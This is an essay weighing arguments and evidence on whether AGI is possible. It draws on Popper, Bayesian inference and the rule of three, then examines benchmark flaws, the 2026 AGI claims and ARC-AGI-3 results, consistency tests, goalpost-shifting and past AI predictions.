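Popper called a claim scientific only if some observation could refute it. By this standard "AGI is impossible" is scientific, because a generally intelligent machine would refute it, but "AGI is possible" is not, because no observation could refute it. Popper didn't think a claim was false just because it couldn't be refuted, and adding a deadline can make such a claim refutable, as in "a machine will pass this test by 2030". He also thought that passing a test never proves a theory, and wrote in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (reprinted 2025) that a theory whose predictions come true has passed only "for the time being". So each year without AGI is consistent with the impossibility claim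 but doesn't prove it.

People also have to recognise a counterexample as one. If you find a black bird on a lake, someone can still deny that it is a swan. People rarely disagree about whether a bird is a swan, but they often disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your keys are in the house. You search it in a way that would find them 90% of the time if they were there, and you find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are in the house is now

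$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx0.09,$$

or about 9%. The 0.1 is the chance of missing keys that are there, and the 1 is the chance of finding nothing if they aren't. If you had only glanced around, with a 10% chance of finding them, the probability would have dropped only to about 47%. So finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search was likely to succeed.

A second search as good as the first would lower the 9% to about 1%, but only if it could find what the first one missed. If the keys are behind the sofa and you never look there, you learn nothing new by repeating the search.

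To apply this to AGI, we need the probability that researchers would have built it by now if it were possible. Computers in 2000 were far less powerful than today's, so someone might put the probability of success by that year at 5%. The failures up to 2000 should then have lowered a 50% belief that AGI is possible only to about 49%. Someone who instead put the probability of success at 90% should have dropped from 50% to about 9%. Nobody can measure this probability, so people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same failures.

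Statisticians use a similar idea to put a limit on how often something happens. Suppose 300 patients take a new drug and none of them has a stroke. If the drug caused strokes in 1% of patients, the chance of seeing none would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049.$$

This is just under 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if an event doesn't happen in $n$ independent trials, its rate is probably below $3/n$. This is called the rule of three, and it works because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$.

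The rule works only if the trials are a fair sample. If all 300 patients were adults, the result might not hold for children. The AI designs tried so far aren't a fair sample of all possible designs, because researchers tried the ones they could think of and afford. The rule also can't show that a rate is zero. A doctor may be able to ignore a side effect that affects one patient in a billion, but if one design in a billion worked, AGI would be possible.

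A new version of a program can succeed where the last one failed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. In April 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, wrote "We do not yet have AGI" in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and pointed to the gap between people and AI. Shortly afterwards, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. Even three hundred failures by GPT-5.5 would have put a limit only on that model's success rate, so they could not have ruled out Astra's scores.

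### Who has to prove what

The lack of a proof that AGI is possible, or that it is impossible, does not by itself establish the opposite. Philosophers call this kind of inference an argument from ignorance. A lack of evidence matters only if we would expect to have the evidence by now. Suppose an employer promises to phone the successful applicant by Friday. An applicant who has heard nothing by Saturday has probably not got the job, but could have concluded very little from hearing nothing by the Tuesday before.

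Each side in a dispute often says that the other has the burden of proof, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "burden-tennis". Criminal courts need a rule about this because they have to reach a verdict, and they presume innocence because a wrongful conviction seems worse than a wrongful acquittal. In a dispute about what could exist, we don't have to reach a verdict, so we can leave the question open.

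People should support whatever they claim, even when the claim is negative. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, so they need an argument that covers every machine. Someone who says that AGI already exists has to state a standard and show that some machine meets it. Landgrebe and Smith complain that people who expect AGI can't support their view with theoretical arguments. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that theory proves AGI possible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible.

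### Flawed benchmarks

Companies usually report progress in AI as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems. A model must change a program's code to fix a fault, and the solution counts as correct if the changed program passes automatic checks.

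Leading models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that experts had reviewed. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies had seen some of the problems during training (contamination). GPT-5.2 could reproduce one official solution exactly from a short piece of the problem description.

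Contamination inflates models' scores, while checks that reject correct solutions lower them. Only contamination, then, supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that high scores exaggerate what models can do.

They also point out that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, although they acknowledge that its tasks are harder. That figure is out of date, because scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But the new figure isn't reliable either, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the checks, for example, covered so little that incomplete solutions could pass. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

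Landgrebe and Smith also give examples from other benchmarks. Researchers hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could still guess the hidden options, presumably because they had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will, on average, be about 15 points above the mean.

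This is a good reason not to take benchmark scores at face value. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it doesn't prove their thesis, just as a broken thermometer doesn't prove that a patient has no fever. They also acknowledge that models are still improving on tests that are harder to contaminate, though more slowly.

Landgrebe and Smith do predict that constantly renewed tests with unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was in no training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they meant the changing, non-ergodic surroundings in which people live. To test the prediction fairly, they would need to choose the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knew the results.

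### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

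On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang mentioned OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that he had already declared once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Nvidia benefits if customers believe Huang, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

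The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, a review published on 10 September 2026, similarly found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a level of evidence that would be enough. It also found that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Researchers have proposed many tests for general AI that measure very different things. Turing's test requires human-like conversation. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a chatbot without a body would fail it even if it passed Turing's test. Nils Nilsson's employment test checks whether machines can do paid human jobs.

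The review also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few days after releasing Astra, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra helped to formalise and check it.

To support the claim that AGI exists, Brockman and Huang would need to state a standard and show that Astra meets it. They wouldn't need a method of certifying every possible program, which is what Rice's theorem rules out.

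### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the large difference between Astra's two scores to the set-ups used. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long histories.

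The software around the model let it keep what it had already worked out, just as people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The software didn't solve the games, although The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives it the credit. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too.

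Astra also learned the games quickly. With OpenAI's software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems, because the systems would have to explore more to solve the same game.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said from the start that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and learning these games is only a small part of that. The test can therefore rule out AGI by this definition but can't confirm it. Astra's result does remove the reason ARC Prize gave in April for saying AGI didn't exist yet. By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97%.

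### Easy questions, answered consistently

Human-level AI also has to do what almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

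A small error rate can cause a drop like this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, but twenty in a row only about 54%. This matters for jobs with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result.

The models' mistakes are evidence that they still fall short of people in some ways, especially in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But we can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built every group of questions around one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Similarly, a test of optical illusions would make human eyesight look worse than it is. To judge whether 86% is below human level, we would also need to know how consistently people answer the same questions.

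The exam measures how reliably models do the tasks, not whether they can do them. Given four tries, each of the top five models could solve every group of questions. Like the other benchmarks, it measures existing systems and can't show what later ones will do.

### Changing the definition

Someone can protect a claim from refutation by changing what it means. Suppose a critic says no machine can think, and gives chess as an example of something that takes thought. When a machine becomes world champion, the critic says chess never needed thought. The claim has survived, but it now rules out less. Popper called such changes "conventionalist stratagems" and thought scientists should refuse to make them.

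People who say that AGI has arrived can do the same thing in reverse. If their system fails at a task, they can say that AGI doesn't require that task, and if they never defined AGI, they can say this without changing a definition.

Musser writes that after each advance, such as programs that won at chess or Go, AI researchers used to change the definition so that it still separated machines from people. Now, Musser says, the leading companies are trying to remove that separation. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people have started to use "AGI" for superhuman intelligence or even consciousness, which makes it harder for any system to qualify.

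In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published that list at the end of 2024 as part of a bet, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. They had also said that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. However, a machine can be at human level without succeeding at tasks that most people would fail.

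Researchers have a good reason to replace a test if they discover that a program can pass it in a way they didn't intend, as Block's giant table of conversations would pass the Turing test. The change looks more evasive if the only objection to the old test is that a program passed it. People can avoid this suspicion by committing in advance to the tasks, the pass mark and the conditions of the test.

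### Predictions of "never" and "soon"

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought that people had mostly generalised from the machines they had seen, which were each designed for a very limited purpose. The limits of those machines were weak evidence about what machines with other designs could do. Machines now learn from experience, and language models use words properly in most conversations.

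In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a more specific prediction about translation. In his example, a child looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to work this out. The computer would need general knowledge about the world, and he dismissed as absurd the idea of giving it a whole encyclopedia of such knowledge.

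Bar-Hillel was right that general knowledge is needed, and today's language models get it by training on huge amounts of text. They interpret this sentence easily. His argument assumed that programs could obtain knowledge only in certain ways, and it failed when researchers found another.

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened by 1967. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which was also wrong.

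Examples like these don't give us a fair success rate for either group, because people tend to retell the most embarrassing ones. Events can refute a prediction of "never" but can't confirm it, so all the settled ones are failures. A machine that does one supposedly impossible task doesn't refute the claim that no machine can do everything people do.

A prediction that misses its deadline doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Herbert Simon's deadline.
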